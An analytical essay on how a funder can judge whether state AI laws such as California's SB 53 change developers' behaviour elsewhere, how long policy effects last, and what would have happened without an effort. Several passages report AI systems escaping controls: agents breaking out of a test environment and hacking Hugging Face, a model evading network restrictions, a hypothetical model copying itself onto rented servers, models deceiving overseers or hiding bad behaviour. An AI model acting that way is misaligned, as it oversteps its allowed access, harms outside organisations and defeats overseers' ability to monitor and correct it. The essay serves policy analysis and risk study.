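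The spread of the text is well documented, but a change in developers' conduct outside California remains unproven. It is early to expect such evidence, because as of early December 2026 SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect.

### Information that people elsewhere can use

A law can help people in other countries without binding anyone there. If a developer in California reports that its model deceived its overseers, a laboratory in London could check its own models for the same behaviour. For this to work, the report has to contain new information and reach someone who can use it, and that person has to act on it.

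SB 53 makes the second condition difficult to meet. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A count of incidents might persuade legislators that a problem exists, but it would be less useful to an engineer who needs to know what went wrong.

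The definition of an incident also leaves out many near misses. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped from a company's network and copied itself onto rented servers without injuring anyone, it would not meet that test. The developer would still have to report the escape if the model had used deception to get around its controls, but only if this happened outside a test designed to elicit deception and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise the state might never learn of the escape, even though it would be a valuable warning.

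More people could read Illinois's audits, because the version of the bill its Senate passed requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. How useful these reports are will depend on how much the developers redact to protect trade secrets and security.

### A precedent for national law, or a target for it

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no federal law. A federal law could extend a state's ideas to the whole country at once, but it could also override the state's law, which is called pre-emption.

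Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied certain broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC disputes that a president or an agency has the power to override state laws.

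Pressure can weaken a local law before a court rules on it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while it faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on either suit.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 315. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026).

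The bill changed direction after the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would replace the original clause with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November. No federal statute currently overrides the three state laws.

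Federal pre-emption would not necessarily waste the work that went into the state laws. If Congress replaced Illinois's audit requirement with an identical federal one, it would apply to developers in all fifty states. If Congress instead required only a short yearly statement and overrode everything stricter, developers would have fewer duties than before. The group seeking the funder's money therefore needs to judge which federal law its campaign makes more likely. California and Illinois have prepared for a good outcome with clauses that let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. California's clause covers incident reporting, while the Illinois Senate's version covers the whole act and requires the federal standard to include audits.

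The resemblance between the FRONTIER Act and the state laws doesn't prove that one caused the other. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that two governments may write similar rules because they face the same problem. The shared sentences and the governor's proposal show that New York drew on California's law. To show that Congress drew on the state laws, the group would need comparable evidence, such as drafting notes or testimony from the bill's staff.

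Supporters of state laws also value them as experiments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia calling states "laboratories of democracy". Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. If he is right, a demanding law in a small state could fail at the first step of the Brussels effect, because firms would leave instead of complying.

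### Developers the law can't reach

SB 53's main duties don't apply to a developer with revenue of less than $500 million, and the law doesn't count a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. The legislators acknowledged that models below these thresholds may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. Sparing small companies these duties is reasonable in a local statute, but it weakens the claim that the law improves safety worldwide if later developers can reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power.

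Foreign developers are even harder to influence. Illinois has some influence over companies that want to operate there, because from 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A laboratory that serves only Chinese customers doesn't have that reason to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies often already make separate products for China, so not applying a foreign rule to those products may cost little extra. Developers might also move some work out of a strict state, which would offset part of the law's benefit.

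A state law could still influence a Chinese laboratory through published information or an international agreement. The group's case would then depend on those routes, so evidence that American companies follow one standard across the United States would not help.

### A good local law with a weak route

In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban could save a worker from losing her job to a software error that no person reviewed. That benefit doesn't depend on what happens in other states.

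The route to a better long-run outcome is much weaker. An employer could have a manager review dismissals in California and leave its software and its practice elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some EU rules on worker-management systems to spread through the market, but they meant requirements on how the systems work, which cost more to vary from place to place than a rule about who makes the final decision. Other legislatures could easily copy the Californian ban, but even if every country did, developers could go on building superintelligence much as before. An argument that the ban strengthens a habit of keeping people in charge of machines would need evidence that the habit carries over from personnel departments to AI laboratories, and the ban would be only one of very many influences.

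Congress may nevertheless be less likely to override the firing law than SB 53, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced preserves state rules for those who deploy and use AI. The country's governors took a similar position in November, calling for the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states keep the authority to protect workers, consumers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A law can be secure and widely copied because it avoids the decisions that matter most for the long run.

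### Questions for the advocacy group

The funder can start by asking whose conduct the law would change, which provision would change it, and what those people would do differently outside the state. The answer needs to be specific enough to check, such as "Developers will test every new model for deception before using it internally" rather than "Developers will be more careful." She can then ask whether the law reaches the developers that matter, whether they already do this voluntarily, and how much it would cost them to do it only where the law applies.

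If the group expects other legislatures to copy the provision, she needs to know which one is likely to do so and whether it would otherwise have passed something stronger. If the group expects the law to produce useful information, she can ask who will receive the reports and what decision they could change. If it expects the law to set a federal precedent, she can ask which clause Congress would adopt and how the campaign's value would change if Congress adopted a weaker one and overrode state laws.

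Some answers should make her suspicious. The group may point to the size of California's economy without naming a practice that would be costly for companies to vary by place, or count the states that passed similar bills without showing that anyone behaved differently afterwards. It may credit the law with frameworks that companies published before the law existed, or treat a governor's hope that other states will follow as evidence that they have. It may switch routes whenever one fails, from the market to copying and then to Congress, without giving evidence for any of them. She can ask the group which route it considers most likely and what she should expect to see within two years if it is right.

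## Estimating how long the effect would last

If the advocacy group convinces the funder that its law would change what developers do elsewhere, she still needs to know how long the change would last. The benefit would be smaller if Congress overrode the law after two years, or if the state would have passed the same law a year later without the campaign.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

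*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) splits the value of an effort into three factors. Each factor describes a state of affairs that the effort brings about or prolongs, such as a law being in force. Significance is the average value that state adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the share of that time that is due to the effort.

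To make this exact, let V be the total value the state of affairs contributes if the effort goes ahead, and T the time it lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the effort makes to V and T, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Then:

significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

When we multiply the three, T and ΔT cancel and leave ΔV, the change in value. A contingency of 1 means the state of affairs would never have existed without the effort, and 0 means it would have lasted just as long anyway.

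MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate this with a state of affairs whose value doubles each period. The event makes it exist in all four periods, rather than only the second and third.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if it exists | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Exists without the event | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exists with the event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persistence is 4, and contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods are due to the event. Those two periods add 1 + 8 = 9. Significance is the average over those two periods only, which is 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as the sum of the two periods. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, would wrongly give 7.5.

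These definitions work best for an effort that makes something last longer. Suppose a campaign adds an audit requirement to a bill that would pass anyway and last just as long. The change in duration is zero, so the formula for significance would divide by zero. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version, in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the four-period example, significance becomes 15/4 and contingency 9/15, and multiplying both by the persistence of 4 still gives 9.

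### Why separate averages can mislead

A funder rarely knows any of the three factors for certain. She can use expected values for V and T, defining significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. But MacAskill and his co-authors warn against estimating each factor's average separately and multiplying the results, because the product of the averages usually differs from the average of the product.

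Two hypothetical laws show how large the error can be. Neither would exist without a campaign, so contingency is 1 for both. Each is equally likely to pass in a strong form, which adds 10 units of value a year, or a weak form, which adds 1. A strong version of the first law provokes opponents to repeal it after 2 years, while a weak version lasts 50. The first law is therefore worth either 20 units or 50, an average of 35. The second law lasts 50 years if it is strong and 2 if it is weak, so it is worth either 500 units or 2, an average of 251.

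Both laws last 26 years on average and have an average significance of 5.5 units a year. Multiplying these averages gives 143 units for each law, which is about four times the true figure for the first and little more than half the true figure for the second. AI laws may well resemble the first, since developers have the most reason to fight the rules that cost them the most.

### An invented reporting rule

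A hypothetical campaign persuades a state to make AI developers report serious incidents from 2027. Without the campaign, the state would have adopted the same rule in 2030. Either way, another law replaces it in 2032. The rule lasts five years instead of two, so its persistence is 5 and its contingency is 3/5. If a year of reporting is worth one unit, the campaign adds 3 units.

Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that Congress copies the rule's text into national law, adding a provision that would otherwise have been missing for 50 years. The provision is a second state of affairs, so the funder estimates its value separately and adds it to the first. If a year of the provision is also worth one unit, the expected gain is 0.1 × 50, or 5 units. This is more than the 3 units from the certain effect, and it brings the campaign's total value to 8 units.

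The funder should therefore look harder at the second effect, where her inputs are also weakest. If the chance of copying is 6 per cent instead of 10, the two effects are equal. If Congress would have added the provision five years later anyway, the second effect is worth only half a unit, but she needs separate evidence about what Congress would have done to settle that. If the state's text is weak and displaces a better national provision, the second effect is negative.

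Even 50 years falls far short of the centuries or longer that a long-run effect requires.

### Washing out

Washing out is the fading of an action's expected effects over time. It can happen because the change ends, as when a legislature repeals a good law, or because the change would have happened eventually anyway, as when the legislature would have passed the same law a few years later. If most effects wash out within a few decades, the enormous number of people who may live later adds little to the case for a local effort.

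*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, models how slowly an effect has to fade for an effort aimed at the far future to do more good than one aimed at the present. In the paper's example, a foundation can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for example through research on pandemics. Tarsney estimates that the public health grant would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health). The target state for the risk grant is the existence of an intelligent civilisation in the part of the universe we can reach, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come at least 1,000 years from now.

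He deliberately assumes that the grant has a tiny chance of success. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years to surviving that period, it could raise its probability of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he credits the grant with two trillionths of the one-point increase, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety spending is half a million times higher per dollar.

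Tarsney models washing out as "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the grant had saved. If humanity had died out instead, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or settlers might arrive from elsewhere in the universe, and take humanity's place. If r is the expected number of such events per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ. With one event per thousand years on average, that chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

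### How rare the nullifying events must be

In Tarsney's "steady state" model, humanity never settles other stars and keeps producing about as much welfare as it does now, which he puts at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years each year. Multiplying this by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives an expected gain of 0.00012 life years for each year the grant's effect lasts. To match the 10,000 life years from public health, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, so r has to be below about 0.000000012 per year. Tarsney considers that very demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might by itself be higher.

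The "cubic growth" model assumes that humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people living around each star. The number of stars it can reach grows with the cube of time, so most of the grant's value comes late, provided no nullifying event happens first. Over much of the range, making such events ten times rarer raises the grant's value about ten thousandfold. In this model, the risk grant is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks r may well be that low but doesn't regard it as obvious.

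The thresholds also depend on his pessimistic assumptions about the grant. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day held a hundred times as much welfare as it does today, the steady-state threshold would rise to 0.006 per year. The risk grant would then be the better choice even if a nullifying event happened about every 170 years.

Tarsney next allows for uncertainty about which model is right. He assumes at least a one in a thousand chance of interstellar settlement. If settlement happens, he assumes at least a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events come no more than once in a million years. These two assumptions are enough to make the risk grant about 47 times as good as the public health grant. Adding small probabilities of faster travel and of vast populations of simulated minds powered by stars makes it more than a hundred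 billion times as good.

The model ranks the grants by expected value alone, so it doesn't discount a probability for being tiny. Tarsney says the risk grant's advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Choosing by expected value alone raises problems well beyond duration, and people who reject it could accept his figures and still prefer the public health grant.

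Tarsney expects the effects of reforming institutions or social values to disappear sooner than those of reducing existential risk, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. A funder applying his thresholds would probably need to use a much higher r for a state law than for work on pandemics.

The contrast with extinction can be overstated, though. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation after human extinction if most other mammals survived. Even if no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations were about as good as ours, preventing human extinction could be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears.

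### How long policies last

Tarsney had to guess at r, but there is some evidence about how quickly the effects of ordinary laws fade. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing measures that passed with measures that failed when the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote probably has about as much support as one that wins 49 per cent, so if the first is far more likely to be law decades later, the result of the vote is probably the reason. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) gives the study's abstract.

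He estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, a little under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with a little under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Many of the rejected policies passed in the first few years or decades after the vote, and then the gap narrowed more slowly. The comparison covers both kinds of washing out, because it counts later repeals of policies that passed and later adoption of policies that failed.

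Organisations that evaluate policy campaigns have typically assumed that a victory adds about five years to the life of a policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100 years. His data are best explained by people no longer paying attention after the vote. He found no evidence that policies last because voters come to support them. Inattention would also let a bad law survive long after voters would have rejected it.

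*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a smaller study of local votes, gives a less encouraging result. It compared American municipalities that narrowly passed a referendum on conserving land with those that narrowly rejected one. Those that rejected it later held about 0.5 more referendums each and passed about 0.28 more. A campaign that claimed the full value of a narrow win would be ignoring these later attempts.

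The invented reporting rule depends on a provision staying out of national law for 50 years. Freitas-Groff's results make that long a gap believable for some policies, but there are reasons to expect a shorter one here. He found that the effect of a victory fades faster when legislators can bargain over the details, because a failed bill often passes later in a weaker form. Reporting deadlines and penalties are easy to bargain over. Policies also persist less when public interest in them is expected to grow, and interest in AI is unlikely to decline as the systems become more powerful. The effect of a victory also fades faster for popular policies, because they are more likely to pass eventually. He estimates that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55 per cent support.

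His data also can't show whether a policy that remained in force still achieved anything. For example, a state could keep an incident-reporting rule long after every company it covered had closed.

Freitas-Groff estimates that half of the effect of passing a policy is gone after about 50 years. If it kept halving every 50 years, about a millionth would remain after 1,000 years, when Tarsney begins to count long-run effects. That fraction is too pessimistic, because the fading slowed over the century Freitas-Groff studied, but nobody has comparable data for longer periods. The safer conclusion is that a typical law can outlast the politicians who passed it by decades. A law would probably have to change something more durable than itself to have a long-run effect.

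### Institutions that lasted for centuries

Some social arrangements have lasted much longer than a century. Genetic evidence shows that many Indian caste groups have married almost entirely within their own group for thousands of years. In the geneticist David Reich's analysis, a third of the groups were at least as closed to outsiders as Ashkenazi Jews. Peoples related to those who helped shape Indian society seem to have set up weaker class systems in ancient Persia, Greece and Rome that never became comparable to caste. This suggests that caste was not inevitable, though something about ancient Indian politics may have made it inevitable there. In that case, caste would be extremely persistent, but any one decision that led to it would have made almost no difference to whether it arose.

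Other old customs have ended fairly quickly. In *Mabiki*, the historian Fabian Drixler describes eastern Japan in the eighteenth century, where perhaps one child in three died by infanticide and many villages accepted the practice. Local governments began paying poor parents and made most women report their pregnancies. By 1850 a typical couple was raising four or five children. One reviewer thinks abortion explains more of the missing births than infanticide does, but either way a widespread custom declined within a few generations.

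An institution can also outlast most of the good it was meant to do. ScotsCare, a London charity, was founded to help Scots in the city, who were then poor and faced discrimination. It still operates long after its founders' deaths, but the need they had in mind has largely gone. Its persistence has been very high, but its significance by the founders' standard has presumably fallen.

These cases show that extreme persistence is possible, but the funder can't use them to judge how likely it is, because people remember the customs and institutions that survived and forget most of those that didn't. The referendum data are better for estimating a rate because they include the failures.

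### Whether AI could make institutions permanent

MacAskill argues that history is a poor guide to how long institutions will last once advanced AI exists. Society could change unpredictably and then settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball settles into a slot. He points out that in the past, people who wanted to control the future died, couldn't choose the next generation's values and couldn't build institutions certain to carry out their wishes. New technology could remove all three limits.

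His main example is a scenario from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then gives this AGI control of the government, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the dominant power reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. Human judges have no such check, because they can't ask a constitution's dead authors what they meant.

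MacAskill thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. He also describes routes that need no written constitution. A ruler could live indefinitely or copy himself as a digital mind. A generation could design its successors to share its values, or people could alter their own minds so that no new evidence would change their beliefs.

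Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of society as locked in if its long-run form was notably uncertain before some moment and far fewer forms are plausible afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. If one of two rival countries gained permanent control of the world, its government might change many times, but the long-run future could still differ from the one its rival would have produced.

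MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This is one philosopher's judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events that would cause the fall will happen.

The argument is strongest as a reply to people who think only extinction can have permanent effects. It is much weaker as a forecast, because someone would first have to solve the alignment problem, and the AGI would need enough power to defeat every challenger for as long as the constitution was meant to last. No experiment could confirm that it would keep that power for thousands of years. If alignment failed, the AGI's own goals might become permanent instead.

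### What rapid change would do to small reforms

The changes that could make some institutions permanent could also undo earlier small reforms. MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring many new technologies within years or decades. A state rule on incident reports depends on companies to write the reports, officials to read them and courts to punish anyone who lies. A government run by AI might not need any of these. Similarly, Freitas-Groff thinks policies in general may last so long politically that new technology makes them obsolete before voters repeal them.

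A local effort could therefore last a few years or an extremely long time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lock-in has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2040, and that the provision from the reporting rule has a 50 per cent chance of still being in national law then. Suppose also that, if both happen, the provision has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming part of a permanent constitution that would otherwise have lacked it. The combined probability is one in 10,000. If the constitution lasts a million years, this adds 100 years to the expected length of the effect, far more than the 8 years from the earlier calculation.

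Almost all of that result comes from the one-in-a-thousand guess, for which the funder has no data. She would also need reason to think the provision would do good for a million years. A reporting rule written for the companies of 2027 could become a permanent nuisance, or a permanent excuse for a future government to monitor its critics. If lock-in is a real possibility, a clause requiring legislators to review the law every ten years could be more valuable than one that makes the law hard to repeal.

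A proposal can sound relevant to lock-in even if nobody has shown that it would help. For example, MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists potential actions that he says nobody has vetted deeply.

A short-lived rule can also matter by changing a decision whose effects outlast it. Suppose that in 2031 a developer has to report that its most capable model deceived its overseers, and a government reads the report and abandons a plan to put the model in charge of its army. The reporting rule still disappears in 2032, but its effect could last as long as the regime it prevented would have. To make this case for the campaign, the advocacy group would have to explain why such a decision is likely to arise before 2032, and why the government wouldn't otherwise have learned about the deception.

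## Asking what would have happened without the effort

A rule that forces a developer to report a deceptive model adds nothing if a newspaper would have printed the story that week anyway. To judge how much of a result is due to the effort, the funder needs to know what other people would have done without it and how they would react to it.

### How a successful effort can leave the world unchanged

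An effort is replaceable if somebody else would have done the same thing about as soon and about as well. Suppose the funder pays for a test of whether AI models can break into computers when a company is about to release a similar one. Her test may work perfectly and have hundreds of users, but the number of users doesn't measure what her money changed.

Other people can also offset an effort by reacting to it, which is called displacement; they may do less because somebody else has done more. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to AI companies that respond to safety work by taking more risk. For example, a company might accept a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident from each new model. A technique that halves the risk of any given model lets the company build a more capable one and return to 2 per cent. If the company stops at 1.5 per cent,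 part of the benefit remains. If it trusts the technique too much and ends up at 3 per cent, the technique has done harm.

Opponents may push back, for instance by lobbying for a weaker law, or the activity may move somewhere the effort doesn't reach. Either reaction can cancel the effort's effect completely, but often cancels only part of it, so the funder has to estimate how much remains.

### Safety work that companies would have paid for

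A second post on the forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), gives a simple model of replaceability at AI companies. Companies gain commercially from some safety work, because an AI that causes harm damages their brand and brings lawsuits and regulation. They therefore fund safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities (making AI more powerful). At this equilibrium, a company has no reason to move money in either direction.

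For example, a company might have four possible safety projects, each costing $10 million. The projects would save it $40 million, $25 million, $16 million and $8 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. Spending $10 million on capabilities would earn it $15 million, so it would fund the first three projects but not the fourth.

If a foundation pays for the $16 million project, the company puts the $10 million it saves into capabilities. The amount of safety work doesn't change, and the foundation has in effect donated to capabilities research. If the foundation pays for the $8 million project instead, the company still funds the other three, and there is one more safety project than there would have been. But that gain disappears if the new project prevents many of the same lawsuits as the $16 million project and lowers its value to $12 million, because the company then drops the $16 million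 project and three remain.

The model assumes that companies care only about profit, can tell what safety work earns them, and treat outside work as a substitute for their own. Its author doubts the first assumption and thinks some companies may spend to prevent catastrophe for its own sake. The second can also be wrong. A company that has never considered a technique might start paying for it after outsiders show that it works, in which case the outside work increases the company's spending.

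The author also grants that people who care about catastrophic risk may do the same job better. A company could earn its $16 million by removing a model's bad behaviour or by hiding it from customers, and hiding it might produce a deceptive AI. A researcher who insists on removing it makes a difference even though the project would have gone ahead without her. The funder will find it hard to check whether the behaviour was removed or hidden, because both versions may pass the same tests.

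In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. This is consistent with the model, since a company that follows its profits will leave out measures that mainly protect other people. So the funder can't assume that a company will adopt a safety measure just because it is well known and useful.

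It may also change what she pays for. If companies aren't using the methods they have, another method could go unused too. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, Bengio and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature and say that progress depends mainly on common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A campaign that got companies to adopt existing filters could therefore add more than a new filter would.

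### When visible incidents set the level of effort

In the post's second equilibrium, visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. As incidents become rarer, awareness and effort fall. Effort settles at whatever level seems adequate given the incidents people can see. The author stresses that this level may be far too low. If AI systems learned to seem well behaved while keeping dangerous goals, incidents would become rarer without the danger shrinking.

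For example, companies and governments might increase their efforts when there are more than ten serious incidents a year and relax when there are fewer. If a charity prevents four of the ten, the companies would cut back over the next few years until there are ten again, and the charity would mostly have saved them money. An effort may therefore have no lasting effect even if nobody else would have done the work.

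The thermostat model assumes that people respond to incidents rather than to forecasts, that their response reduces incidents, and that they relax once incidents are rare. The last assumption is doubtful when the response is a law. In Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, policies tended to stay in force after people stopped paying attention to them. An incident that leads to a law could raise safety effort for decades, even if awareness fades within a year. Budgets and voluntary promises are easier to reverse, so the model probably describes them better.

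The author admits that the adjustment is jerky and that governments may do too little or too much. The author also says the model doesn't cover some work, such as ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying that countries are obeying a treaty, because that work has little effect on how many incidents people see.

### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test environment. They hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named. The post's author thinks this gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, and so moved both equilibria.

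OpenAI did change its conduct. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training and use of models with tools. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

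The cost is harder to establish. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models, so if running those models costs $100 million, monitoring them costs about $20 million more. The percentage applies only to those models, not to OpenAI's whole budget, and the announcement gave no figure for total safety spending before or after the incident. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

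The stricter requirements were still slowing releases in November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In another incident in September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Four months is too short to tell whether effort will fall once incidents become rarer.

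It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the July attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". At a briefing the same day, its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a repeat, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said another reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

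OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have a critical level of hacking ability. Forlini reports that the company's safety policy already committed it to pausing development in that case. Some of the August pause might therefore have happened even if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

The evidence shows that one company made large changes and kept them for months, but not how much spending rose across the industry. It still gives the funder a reason to check how recent her information is. In June, a grant to extend monitoring to OpenAI's unwatched test runs would have filled a gap if OpenAI had agreed to take part, but by September OpenAI was paying for that monitoring itself.

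The gap was not hard to find, either. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely tracking what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the incident, adds that OpenAI's routine monitoring of its customers' use would have caught it.

### Whether preventing small incidents can do harm

The post concludes from the thermostat model that if a very large warning could persuade governments to agree on a treaty before AI systems are able to take over the world, safety work that makes such warnings less likely may be slightly harmful. It describes the harm as slight partly because somebody else might have prevented the incidents anyway. Small incidents can also prompt safety work that prevents larger ones, so allowing small incidents would not reliably produce a big warning.

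Others have made a similar argument about working inside AI companies. Remmelt's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects to doing that research at companies trying to build AGI. One form of the objection is that safety teams make a company look safer without making it much safer, so fewer people try to restrict it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at such a company can be the best career step for some of its readers.

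The worry about lost warnings has some merit. OpenAI had the means to monitor its agents more widely before July but did so only afterwards. But the argument depends on governments responding to warnings with good policy, and Wentworth's example of gain-of-function research shows that they may not. According to the post, the world might be better prepared for pandemics now if well-funded groups had been lobbying for preparation before Covid-19. If so, even a warning as large as Covid-19 wasn't enough without people ready to use it.

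A government could also respond with a bad law. If an incident raises the chance of a helpful law by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of an equally harmful one by 0.4 points, its value as a warning is a fifth of what it would be without the risk of the harmful law. People might get used to minor incidents, so that each has less influence than the one before.

Incidents also have victims. The July attack hit five organisations that had no part in OpenAI's test. Bengio and colleagues describe chatbots that reinforced vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans, including in cases that ended in suicide, and a sharp rise in AI-generated sexual images of people who hadn't consented. If a funder turns down a project that would prevent such harms because she wants the warnings, she accepts definite harm to strangers for a political benefit she can't reliably predict. She also has to trust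 that the incidents will stay small, but a company whose precautions allow a minor escape may not be able to contain a serious one.

A funder can often get the warning that a harmful incident would provide without the harm. She could pay investigators to find and publish near misses, or support laws that require companies to report them. She could also help officials understand incidents that have already happened. The post's author mentions a friend in Germany who finds that politicians are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail. She can follow the author's advice to fund policy advocacy and treaty verification without wanting more incidents.

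### The Texas data-centre pause

Texas offers a case for studying displacement, although the outcome isn't settled yet. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the main Texas grid. The same day, the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Abbott wanted to protect the grid, water supplies and local communities, but somebody who hopes to slow AI development might count the pause as progress because companies train and run AI models in data centres.

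The queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres. Together they had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the most electricity the grid has ever had to supply at once. But developers would never have built much of it. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and in September ERCOT left 373 projects out of its first planning study. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, so some scrutiny was coming anyway. A campaigner who claimed to have held back 474 gigawatts would be taking credit for stopping many projects that would not have been built anyway.

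The pause also left developers some ways to proceed. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, or to sites that generate their own power and don't connect to the grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers in a hurry to consider ways to start up without ERCOT's approval.

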